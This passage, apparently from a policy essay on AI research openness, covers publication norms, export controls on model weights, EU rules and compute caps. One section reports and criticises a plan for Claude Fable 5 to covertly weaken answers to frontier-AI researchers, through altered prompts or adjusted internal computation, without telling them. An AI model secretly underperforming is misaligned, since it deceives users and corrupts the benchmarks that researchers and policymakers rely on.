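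The respondents' views also depended on what was being shared. While 84 per cent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. On average, respondents wanted researchers to share results and detailed methods almost always, and to be encouraged but not required to share code, training data and models. OpenAI had shared GPT-2 in roughly this order. The preference need not come from fear of misuse, since preparing code takes time and data may belong to someone else.

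Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industry researchers on sharing, but academics were more likely to answer the survey, and respondents had published less influential work than nonrespondents. They also answered before any company earned much money from language models.

Attempts to turn these attitudes into rules were mild. For its 2020 conference NeurIPS required authors to submit a statement of their work's possible impact, and it rejected four papers on ethical grounds out of more than 9,000 submissions. In May 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, universities and civil society groups, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, which made six recommendations:

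- Researchers should disclose more in their papers about possible harms.
- They should make discussion of those harms a normal part of their work.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
- They should commend people who identify harms.
- Conferences and journals should consider, in peer review, how well authors have dealt with consequences.
- They should set up a separate process for papers that raise particular risks.

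None of these recommendations required anyone to get permission to publish. They were based on the assumption that work would be held back to prevent harm to the public, and were of little help when a company held work back to keep it from competitors.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, data and training method out of the technical report, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did not say which reason applied to which detail.

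In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a similar change at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, based on interviews with seven current and former research scientists. They described a stricter internal review, in which an author had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. One researcher could not imagine the company today publishing Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that underlies almost all current language models.

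The scientists also described papers that the company did not want published because they made its Gemini models look worse than a competitor's. One said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT for fear of seeming to retaliate. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and the company said its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Most of the sources were unnamed, and former employees may have had grievances, but the company did not deny that the rules had changed.

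The six-month wait suggests a commercial motive. A method that helps people do harm is usually about as harmful six months later, but by then it has lost much of its competitive value. Delay can give defenders time to prepare, but that reason does not apply to most papers on training better language models.

Employers have long decided what their staff may publish, and a company need not give away research it paid for. But when a few companies have most of the computing power in a field, their internal reviews largely determine what scientists elsewhere can learn. The First Amendment does not protect those scientists, because it restricts governments, not private employers.

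### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic applied a different kind of control, which limited the tools that other researchers could use. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model for the general public. The launch announcement described automatic filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it, and the user would be told.

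Anthropic left a further restriction, on "frontier LLM development", out of the announcement and disclosed it on page 13 of the system card, a 319-page document about the model's abilities and risks. The restriction covered work such as building the systems that train large language models and designing the chips they run on. Nathan Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in Interconnects, quotes the original wording, which said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer. It could alter the user's request before the model received it, adjust the model's internal calculations, or add a small set of extra weights trained for the purpose.

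*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Very few people build language models, so the limits could affect a much larger share of their requests. If one request in a thousand came from such work, the share could be up to 30 per cent.

The protest began within hours. Lambert, who had led work on open models at the research institute Ai2, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is "categorically misaligned". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, worried about the people who apply AI to cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported a worry that academics could no longer benchmark the model. This was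 a serious scientific objection because a researcher measuring how well Fable could do AI research might have got a falsely low score without knowing it, and policymakers use such scores to judge how fast AI is advancing.

Anthropic backed down by the next day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for making the safeguard invisible. Users can probe a visible safeguard, it said, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim an invisible one more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few mistaken blocks. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

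The technical reason is credible, because people who can see when a filter is triggered can reword a request until it gets through. But the same was true of the filters for hacking and biology, where Anthropic had accepted visible limits from the start. In a second post, *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert gave the obvious alternative of delaying a model's release when a company cannot meet its safety targets.

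The apology concerned only the secrecy. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), dated 11 June, says that the company's apps visibly send requests for help with frontier AI development to an Opus model, while developers who connect their own programs to Fable get a refusal with a reason. The company expected most AI research to be unaffected, but the visible filter also made mistakes. One reader of Lambert's post reported that a question about an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning had triggered it.

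Jacobs writes in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the government soon imposed its own restrictions on access to the model, which led Anthropic to shut it down temporarily.

### Safety or commercial advantage

Anthropic defended the limits as a safety measure. In the system card, it wrote that it feared speeding up AI development in general, and in particular helping developers whose systems posed similar risks "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was unsure how severe these risks were. This passage came from a risk report of February 2026, so the company had raised the concern before it defended Fable's limits.

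Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, found this argument unconvincing. He accepted the limits on hacking and biological weapons but compared the limits on AI research to a Microsoft rule against using its tools to write competing software. He pointed out that Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including Google's paper on the transformer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy made it much easier to believe that AI safety had been hype to justify monopoly. Goldman noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier.

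A profit motive does not show that a developer's safety reason is false. Telling the two explanations apart requires cases in which a developer concerned with safety would act differently from one seeking profit.

| Case | If safety is the reason | If commercial advantage is the reason | What is known about Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor with equally good safeguards | It gets access | It does not | Anthropic's terms ban building any competing model |
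| A careless group that does not compete | It does not get access | The company has no reason to object | The filter reacts to the subject of a request, so it would probably stop such a group too |
| The company's own AI research | The company limits its use of the model | It uses the model freely | Staff used the underlying model extensively before its release |
| Academics who do not build large models | They get access after checks | They get access if they help no competitor | Anthropic announced vetted access for cybersecurity and biology only |

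The first and third cases count most against the safety explanation. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Willison quoted the opposite proposal, in which the company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI work but would let everyone else do so. This promise would put the company at a competitive disadvantage, so it would be good evidence of sincerity. However, it would not stop the frontier from advancing, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one. It would also help the developers Anthropic considers careless.

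Measurements in the system card also weaken the safety case. Anthropic concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing its research scientists, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. But a much smaller speedup could still be useful to both a careless developer and a commercial competitor.

Other conduct supports the safety explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic kept an earlier model of the same class from the general public because of its hacking ability, giving up sales. Fable's filters initially sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, even though biologists are customers, not competitors. The company therefore accepts some losses for safety, but the dangers in these cases were hacking and biological weapons. The limits on AI research cost it little and overlapped with a ban on competitors that was already in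 its terms. Commercial advantage better explains the scope of those limits, even if the safety concern was sincere.

More evidence could change this judgement. Internal documents from before the launch might show whether the people estimating risks or those watching competitors asked for the limits. One heading in the revised card calls the first version "competitive use safeguards", but the phrase may only describe the contract term that version enforced. If Anthropic granted access to a competitor that had passed an independent safety audit, that would be much stronger evidence.

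A company that thinks a careful developer must stay ahead of careless ones would regard its own commercial lead as a safety measure. Its managers could then honestly cite safety as the reason for almost any rule that hurt a competitor.

### Sharing by degrees

Developers can let vetted researchers use a model before the public does, publish a method after a delay, or release a small version and withhold the large one. Shevlane uses the term *structured access* for one such arrangement, in which people use a model through a service its owner controls, without receiving the weights.

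The main advantage of review is that the developer can learn before it does something irreversible. If OpenAI had found wide misuse of the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, it could have withheld the larger versions. Vetting can also distinguish between people who ask the same question for different reasons, which a filter cannot do. By September 2026, according to the introduction to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the company was relaxing biology limits for vetted users through a verification programme and planned a similar programme for cybersecurity. Neither programme was meant for AI researchers.

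Lambert wanted Anthropic to set up such a programme for the AI research community because he saw no reason to refuse academics and non-profit staff. He expected a company to check its customers' identities, and the secrecy had reduced his trust more than an openly announced restriction would have.

The difficulty is that the AI developer would do the vetting. Anthropic has no particular stake in the results of a biologist who applies to it, but an AI researcher may be applying to a competitor, which would see the research plan and could refuse it or answer slowly. Even ordinary users of Fable 5 have to trust Anthropic with their work, because it keeps all traffic on the model for 30 days. It has promised to use this data only for safety and to log all staff access to it, but a competitor's engineers have to take its word for that.

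An outside panel could make the decisions instead, under published rules and a deadline for each answer. The appeal committee in the cryptographers' scheme of 1981 was similar. A panel on AI would need to understand the model's dangerous abilities, which the company knows best. Members with the right expertise would often have worked for a competitor. The panel could at least publish how many requests each company refused and who made them.

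Independent vetting would still leave hard cases such as Lambert's. He helped build Olmo, a family of models that Ai2 publishes with their training data and code. If Fable helped such a project find a better training method, the project would publish it, making it available to careful and careless developers alike. Checking the researcher's identity and intentions would not prevent this. The panel could require him to keep some results private, but it would then be reviewing publications as well as granting access, and the project's purpose is to publish. Lambert responds that science depends on many independent people testing each other's ideas and cannot advance inside a single company.

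## Export licences for AI models and the exemption for published weights

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government issued an unpublished letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use the model. Seventeen months earlier, the government had published a long, detailed rule on exporting model weights, which it never enforced.

### The control of January 2025

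On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the export-control bureau BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of the framework concerned chips. It also added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the Commerce Department's list of controlled items. (An ECCN, or Export Control Classification Number, is the label that tells an exporter which rules apply to an item.)

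The entry covered the weights of closed AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS used the amount of computation as a rough measure of how capable a model was. The law firm put the threshold at about double the computation that the most advanced models of the time had needed. According to Mondaq, BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold but expected some to do so soon.

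Above the threshold, a developer needed a licence to send the weights to any other country. BIS would normally refuse if the recipient had its headquarters outside the United States and 18 allies, such as Britain, Germany and Japan. Organisations from the allied countries could receive weights under a standing exception if they stored them securely. Under the conditions in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, an outside assessor had to certify the data centre every year, and the centre's main server area could not have windows. Few university departments could meet these conditions, although a large cloud company could.

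The rule also covered weights that foreigners trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law. In theory, a laboratory in Brazil could therefore need the US government's permission to send its own model to Argentina.

Two exclusions kept the control from reaching open research. It did not apply to published weights or to closed models weaker than the best published one. The threshold rose whenever someone published a stronger model, because licensing a closed model achieves little if anyone can download a better one. The conditions for data centres also included a statement that nothing in them should "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

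The exclusion for published weights resembles the fundamental research exemption, which also depends on whether the work is open. It is less restrictive than the encryption rules of the 1990s, under which Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to post his code. BIS required a licence to transfer AI model weights privately but not to publish them.

### Classifying a model

Suppose that a laboratory in California trains a closed model with 500 billion parameters on 50 trillion tokens, the words and fragments of words into which developers divide text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

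6 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^26

The total is above 10^26, so the laboratory has to compare its model with the best published one. Suppose matching the published model would take 8 × 10^25 operations. The laboratory's model took more, so neither exclusion applies and the weights fall under 4E091. The table shows how the result changes with the circumstances.

| Model | Best published model | Licence to send the weights abroad? |
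|---|---|---|
| Closed, 6 × 10^25 operations | 8 × 10^25 | No, because it is below the threshold |
| Closed, 1.5 × 10^26 operations | 8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same model after someone publishes a stronger one | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| The same model after the laboratory posts its weights online | Any | No |

The laboratory would probably have failed to get a licence to send the weights to one trusted colleague in Brazil, but it could have published them to the whole world without one. A developer who wanted to share a dangerous model with a few careful people abroad therefore had a legal reason to publish it instead. The 2013 controls on intrusion software had a similar effect, since they could make it legally safer to announce a flaw publicly than to report it privately to the manufacturer.

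BIS could defend excluding published weights, because controlling publication would have interfered with ordinary open research and invited a lawsuit like Bernstein's. Few companies would give away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars merely to avoid applying for a licence. BIS was counting on the developers of the most dangerous models to keep them closed for commercial reasons.

Sharing weights inside the United States could also count as an export, because the *deemed export* rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as sending it to that person's country. The 2025 rule made an exception for permanent, regular employees of companies from the United States and its allies. A foreign engineer on such a company's staff could therefore work with the weights, but a visiting scientist or a doctoral student might not have qualified.

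Comparing models would have been harder in practice than in the example. A developer had to estimate how much computation someone would need to match the best published model, and developers seldom fully disclose such figures. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that developers could classify their own models with the help of official guidance and technical opinions, or ask BIS to classify them.

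A company that trained published weights further and kept the result closed was exempt if the extra training was small. Two professional summaries of the rule disagree about how small, so a researcher relying on the wrong one could have broken the law without knowing it. Mondaq gives the limit as 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the training, whichever is higher, while Perkins Coie gives it as 2.5 × 10^25 or 25 per cent. If the best published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and a company added 4 × 10^25, the company would need a licence under Mondaq's figures but not under Perkins Coie's.

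Computation is also a poor measure of danger over time. An algorithmic insight that halved the computation needed would let the Californian laboratory build an equally capable model with 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. BIS could have lowered the threshold in response, but the rule would then have covered more harmless models trained by older methods. Counting operations has the advantage that a developer can do it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

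### Eighteen months on the books

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told its staff not to enforce the rule.

The text of 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, because an announcement does not repeal a regulation. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO decided that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, but that the instruction not to enforce was a rule. The department should therefore have submitted the instruction to Congress.

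The National Law Review warned in July 2026 that the department could revive the control without notice or public comment. A dormant licence requirement is still a risk for a developer planning a model that would take two years to build.

BIS removed the entry in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also removed the claim over weights trained abroad on American chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* quotes the rule's statement that the 2025 framework "has never been enforced". The control on weights therefore provides no evidence of how much such a licence harms science or how much it protects.

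The new rule restricts computing power instead. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. They also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for companies headquartered in the United States.

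Under this rule, a scientist may publish anything, but a supplier would need a licence to provide a university in Singapore with chips for training a model, because the university has no American parent company. This restricts equipment, and the Corson panel of 1982 considered equipment a more important source of technology loss than open scientific communication.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

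The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic required export licences before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both models days earlier. The National Law Review reported that the letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act and on rules against helping foreign military intelligence. The letter did not appear in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its regulations.

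The episode lasted less than three weeks for Fable:

- On 12 June the department sent its letter, and Anthropic withdrew both models.
- On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners".
- On 1 July Fable came back with additional safeguards. Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

In export law, a "foreign person" includes a foreigner studying or working in the United States without permanent residence. A company that offers a model over the internet usually has each customer's name and payment card but no proof of nationality. It could not easily have obeyed the letter by blocking foreign addresses, because that would have missed foreigners in the United States and shut out Americans abroad.

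The order went much further than the 2025 rule in restricting access to models over the internet, the point that matters most to ordinary researchers. The 2025 rule controlled files of weights, and its conditions for approved data centres expressly allowed them to provide access to a model over the internet. A chemist in Zurich who sent questions to a controlled model would have needed no licence under those conditions, but she needed one under the order.

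Whether answering a question counts as an export is also uncertain. BIS had long advised that renting out computing power did not, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November rule on chips as a significant exception to that advice. Fable's users receive text or code, not the weights. Some answers might contain controlled technical information, but most would not. No court decided the question in June, since the order lasted only a short time.

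Like a targeted restriction, the order applied to only two models and left papers, code and all other models alone. But it barred nearly everyone outside the United States from accessing those two models until someone obtained permission, so it was a justification requirement for any foreign scientist who needed one of them. The second letter named exceptions, but the requirement still applied to everyone else.

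An official could defend the letter by arguing that a rule takes months to write, while a model that can help people break into computers may do damage in days. Publishing the reasons might also have told attackers what the model could do. And an order about access can be reversed, unlike an order about weights, because the developer can restore the service when the danger has passed. Fable's return on 1 July supports this argument.

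Secrecy made the order hard to check, however. The Trump administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February 2026, when the president directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A district court temporarily blocked parts of that action on 26 March. No published evidence shows that the June order was a reprisal. But the public could not compare the government's reasons with its conduct towards other developers, and an honest official could not prove that the order was fair.

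Researchers lost less than the breadth of the order suggests, mainly because few projects can have depended on models that had been available for only three days. The loss was greater for anyone measuring the models. A foreign group that began testing Fable on 10 June had to stop two days later. When it resumed in July, the added safeguards could have changed the results, and the group could not rerun the earlier version to check. With open weights, it could have kept a copy and repeated the test at any time.

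The loss of confidence may outlast the interruption. At the G7 summit in June, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. A scientist planning a three-year study has the same concern about losing access, and can avoid the risk by choosing a weaker model that nobody can withdraw.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

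In the same month, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot by itself impose a general licensing requirement on private companies. Its practical effect depends on how agencies use the powers Congress has already given them, including export control.

By October the administration also had a framework for AI models but had not released the text. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, called the framework a de facto licensing system. He wrote that the public did not know basic facts about it, including which models it covers and who has been allowed to see it. It was also unclear whether a company under the framework may share a model with a foreign government.

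A system can work as licensing even if it doesn't formally require a licence. A developer who believes that the Commerce Department will send a letter like the one of 12 June to anyone who releases a model against its wishes will ask beforehand. The National Law Review noted that OpenAI had reportedly accepted government approval rights over certain customers. OpenAI may have had good reasons to agree, such as wanting help in judging which customers were dangerous. But it had also watched a competitor lose its newest product for nineteen days, so its agreement was not quite voluntary in the ordinary sense.

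It is unclear from the published accounts whether a company may release its model if officials do not answer within a fixed period. If it may, the framework is a form of notice and consultation. "Licensing" is the right word only if the company must wait for approval however long it takes, which would make the framework a justification requirement.

Officials may have reasons to keep parts of such a framework secret. A list of the exact dangerous abilities that trigger review could guide attackers and help a developer train a model to score just below the limits. The government could still publish the procedure, including the deadlines, the scope and the route of appeal, without revealing any test questions.

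Conner's question about foreign governments matters for safety research as well as diplomacy. Another country's testers might find a dangerous flaw that American testers missed. If the framework forbids sharing the model before release, they can't look for such flaws until the public is using it.

### How far open models lag behind

Policymakers considering a licence for American models have to account for Chinese developers who give their weights away. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body within NIST, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was roughly eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier.

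Some evidence suggests a smaller gap. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. The model went to the top of a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A single leaderboard is weak evidence of general ability, because a developer can concentrate on the kind of task it measures. CAISI's broader comparisons are a better guide, but they measure the gap from release dates, and companies usually have stronger unreleased models that outsiders cannot test.

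Chinese open models are also widely used. The National Law Review reported that in mid-2026 they processed about 61 per cent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects programs to many different models. That overstates their share of all AI use, since many large customers buy directly from American developers. The figure for research and development is more informative, with Alibaba's Qwen models the base of about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights.

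Opponents of licensing conclude that it would burden Americans without protecting anyone, because if the government stopped an American laboratory from publishing its weights, a criminal or a foreign army would download a Chinese model instead. Scientists would do the same, so the restriction would mostly change which country's models the world's research depends on. Singapore's national model project, SEA-LION, has already moved to a base from the Chinese Qwen family, and the United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen.

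The strength of this argument depends on which American model the licence would stop. A ban on publishing a model protects people only until somebody else publishes an equally capable one. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it appeared in June 2026. At that time, a ban on publishing any American model no stronger than GLM-5.2 would have protected nobody, but a ban on publishing the weights of the strongest closed American model might have protected people for six to eight months.

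The 2025 rule partly accounted for this difference by releasing a closed model from control as soon as a published model surpassed it. The objection that licences are pointless when better weights can be downloaded therefore applies much more to a general licence for open models than it did to 4E091.

Supporters of control can also reply that keeping the strongest weights private would provide the same six to eight months with every new generation of models, so the best model a criminal could download would always be some months behind the best one available to defenders. That can be long enough to find and repair many security flaws. A developer can also detect misuse of a model that runs on its own servers and cut off the user, whereas people who download a model can train away its safeguards and leave no record.

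The reply is sound only if defenders can use the stronger model during those months. The order of 12 June withdrew Fable from hospitals, banks and software companies abroad along with everyone else. A policy meant to give defenders a head start needs to include foreign defenders, because Americans use foreign software and attacks can spread between countries.

The lag could also change. The rule of November 2026 may slow Chinese developers and lengthen the lag if they depend on American chips in foreign data centres, but the lag may disappear if they find better training methods. A law that assumes a fixed lag could be useless or needlessly strict within a year, which is a reason to tie any control to regular measurements like CAISI's.

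Treating all open weights alike would be hard to justify on this evidence. A frontier model that can break into computer networks could plausibly justify delaying publication, but a small model for recognising birdsong could not. A risk-based control would rely on tests of what a model adds to the tools people already have, and would leave the birdsong model unrestricted without requiring its makers to prove anything. Its weakness is that the developer who wants to publish may be the only one able to run the tests.

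### Whether weights are speech

If Congress or an agency required a licence to publish weights, developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment. The court in *Junger v. Daley* ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, but no comparable ruling covers weights.

The argument against protection is that weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote or can read, and that people download them to make a computer do something. On this view, weights are more like an engine than an essay, and a developer who wants to express an idea about them can write a paper.

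The other side can point out that the law protects digital films, even though nobody can read their files either. Weights also carry knowledge between researchers. A scientist who studies how a model represents grammar, or why it makes a certain mistake, needs the weights themselves, which no paper contains. The comparison with film is imperfect because a film shows what its director chose, while a model's output depends largely on what each user asks for. The argument from research is stronger, but it supports protecting exchange among scientists more clearly than protecting a company that releases weights to win customers.

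In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way.

The government has a practical reason to accept these safeguards. If a licensing requirement for weights lacked them, judges could strike it down, as they briefly did with the encryption rules. That could happen years after officials had come to rely on the requirement, and while a really dangerous model was under review. Safeguards would add some delay and paperwork, but they would make the system much harder to strike down.

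A fixed deadline and a judge's review would also be useful if a court decided that weights were not speech. An official could still misjudge a model or favour one company over another, and these safeguards would limit the damage.

The *Freedman* safeguards, which the encryption rules failed to meet, are a natural model for such protections. For weights, a developer whose model exceeds a published threshold might have to tell the agency that it intends to release them. The agency would then have 30 days to test the model. If it found no serious danger, or did not act in that time, the developer could publish. If it did find a serious danger, it would have to prove this to a judge.

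Under this design, if an agency misses its deadline for a model, the weights become public permanently, whereas an indecent film that Maryland's censors failed to review in time was shown for only a week or two. Thirty days may also be too short to discover what a new model can do, since developers keep finding unexpected abilities in their own models after release.

A judge could reduce the risk by granting one extension when the agency has specific evidence and needs more time to confirm it. The agency could also test models during training. Both measures keep the burden of justification on the government, whereas letting a hold continue until the agency is satisfied would shift it to the researcher.

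The letter of 12 June would not have met Vagle's standard. The published accounts mention no deadline or judge, and the government did not have to prove anything before Anthropic withdrew its models. The standard may not have applied, however, because Anthropic was selling access to a closed model and had not asked to publish anything.

### The European Union's research exemption

The American rule of 2025 exempted published models from control, but publishing a model may trigger regulation under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024.

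Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market. A laboratory can therefore train and experiment on a very large model without meeting the Act's duties for model providers, though other laws still apply.

The difficulty comes when the laboratory shares its work. The Act defines making a model available on the market as supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". Its preamble lists direct download as one way to do this. A company that posts weights for anyone to use has probably put the model on the market, even if its staff see the release as a contribution to science. People can then use the model for any purpose, so the company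 would also find it hard to claim that the model exists solely for research.

A university has a better argument, because it can say that posting a model alongside a paper is not a commercial activity. That argument is weaker if a company paid for the work or the university runs a paid service with the same model. The wording is quite unclear on joint projects, which are common in AI because few universities can pay for large training runs alone.

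The duties under the EU's AI Act are lighter than a licence. The provider of a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, must write technical documentation, help companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act excuses providers of genuinely open models from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for serious dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. They must notify the European Commission, but they do not need its approval before they publish.

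The Californian laboratory's model, with its 1.5 × 10^26 operations, shows how differently the two systems treat the same act.

| What the laboratory does | American rule of 2025, had it been enforced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on the model privately | No licence, unless a foreigner without an exemption gets the weights | Exempt as research |
| Sends the weights to one colleague in Brazil | Licence needed, and BIS would normally refuse it | No duty, because the model has not gone on the EU market |
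| Posts the weights for everyone | No licence | Duties for systemic risk, if the posting counts as commercial |

The European approach fits the danger better in one way, because its duties grow with the number of people who have a model. A model that everyone can download can do more harm than one that only a single colleague has. The European threshold is also ten times lower than the American one, and it does not rise automatically when a better model is published. A laboratory could therefore take on the duties for systemic risk by releasing a model weaker than one already on Hugging Face.

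Legal duties can discourage a research group with little money from publishing almost as effectively as a licence requirement. The group has to pay for tests and legal advice before anyone benefits from its work, so it may publish the paper but withhold the weights. However, the group makes that decision itself and can reverse it later without waiting for official approval.

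## Proposals to restrict AI capability research itself

Licensing model weights does not stop researchers from sharing the ideas behind a better model in a paper or in conversation. Some proposals would therefore restrict *capability research*, which aims to make AI systems more capable rather than safer. Of the four proposals below, Senator Josh Hawley's bill is aimed at China, while the other three respond wholly or partly to the fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe.

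| Design | What it bars | Who decides | How to get an exception | How officials find breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's bill (2025) | AI research in or with China, trade in AI technology, investment in Chinese AI | Congress; the Commerce Secretary enforces | No procedure in the published summaries | Ordinary investigation, backed by heavy penalties |
| Classification, as with nuclear secrets | Sharing research of a kind that an agency declares secret | Agencies that Congress empowers | The agency declassifies the work | Leak investigations, often after publication |
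| MIRI's draft agreement (2025) | Research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or weakens verification | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Researchers ask the body to redraw the boundary | Interviews, auditors, whistleblowers, inspections |
| Plan A (2026) | Particular methods, once governments have seen them and agreed on a ban | The United States and China | None needed before a ban | Monitors in data centres and public research logs |

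### Why a cap on computing may not hold

Computing is the easiest part of AI to limit, because the chips are expensive and inspectors can count them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium based on such a limit. The main argument for restricting ideas as well is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a fixed cap permits 27 times as much effective training after three years, or 216 times as much if it falls sixfold a year.

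The threefold rate comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's Technical Governance Team. MIRI stopped publishing most of its own research in 2018. *Superintelligence* means AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. At the threefold rate, a legal run would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

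Governments could lower the cap every year to cancel the gain, but they would soon have to police very small machines. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. Sixteen chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The table shows how quickly they could exceed the cap after three years of cuts.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Value of a fixed cap after three years | Cap that would cancel the gain | Time for 16 chips to reach it |
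|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6 times | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4 months |
| 3-fold | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 5.3-fold | 150 times | 6.7 × 10^21 | 5 days |
| 6-fold | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 3 days |

The annual rates of 1.8 and 5.3 come from the two ends of the 95 per cent confidence interval in the study behind MIRI's figure. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that interval implies a gain of between 6-fold and 150-fold. A sixfold annual gain is slightly above the range of annual rates, but it could become realistic if AI systems take over much of the research.

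The estimate may also be too high for the small training runs that a cap would allow. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the measured gain appears only in large runs, and that small models have improved far more slowly. Researchers also made these gains while their supply of chips was growing fast. Testing a new method takes computing power, so a strict cap would probably slow the discovery of better methods even without a ban on the research.

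Scher and colleagues make two further arguments that do not depend on the average rate of progress. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, worth about two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could make a treaty's limits obsolete before officials could react. The second is that someone might find a way to build AI that needs few chips. Nobody can put a reliable probability on such a discovery, but it would make a cap on computing close to useless.

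Together these points make a good case that a cap on computing would weaken over time, but not that it would fail within three years. At the slow end of the range, officials would still have months to notice an illegal run on 16 chips.

### Hawley's bill

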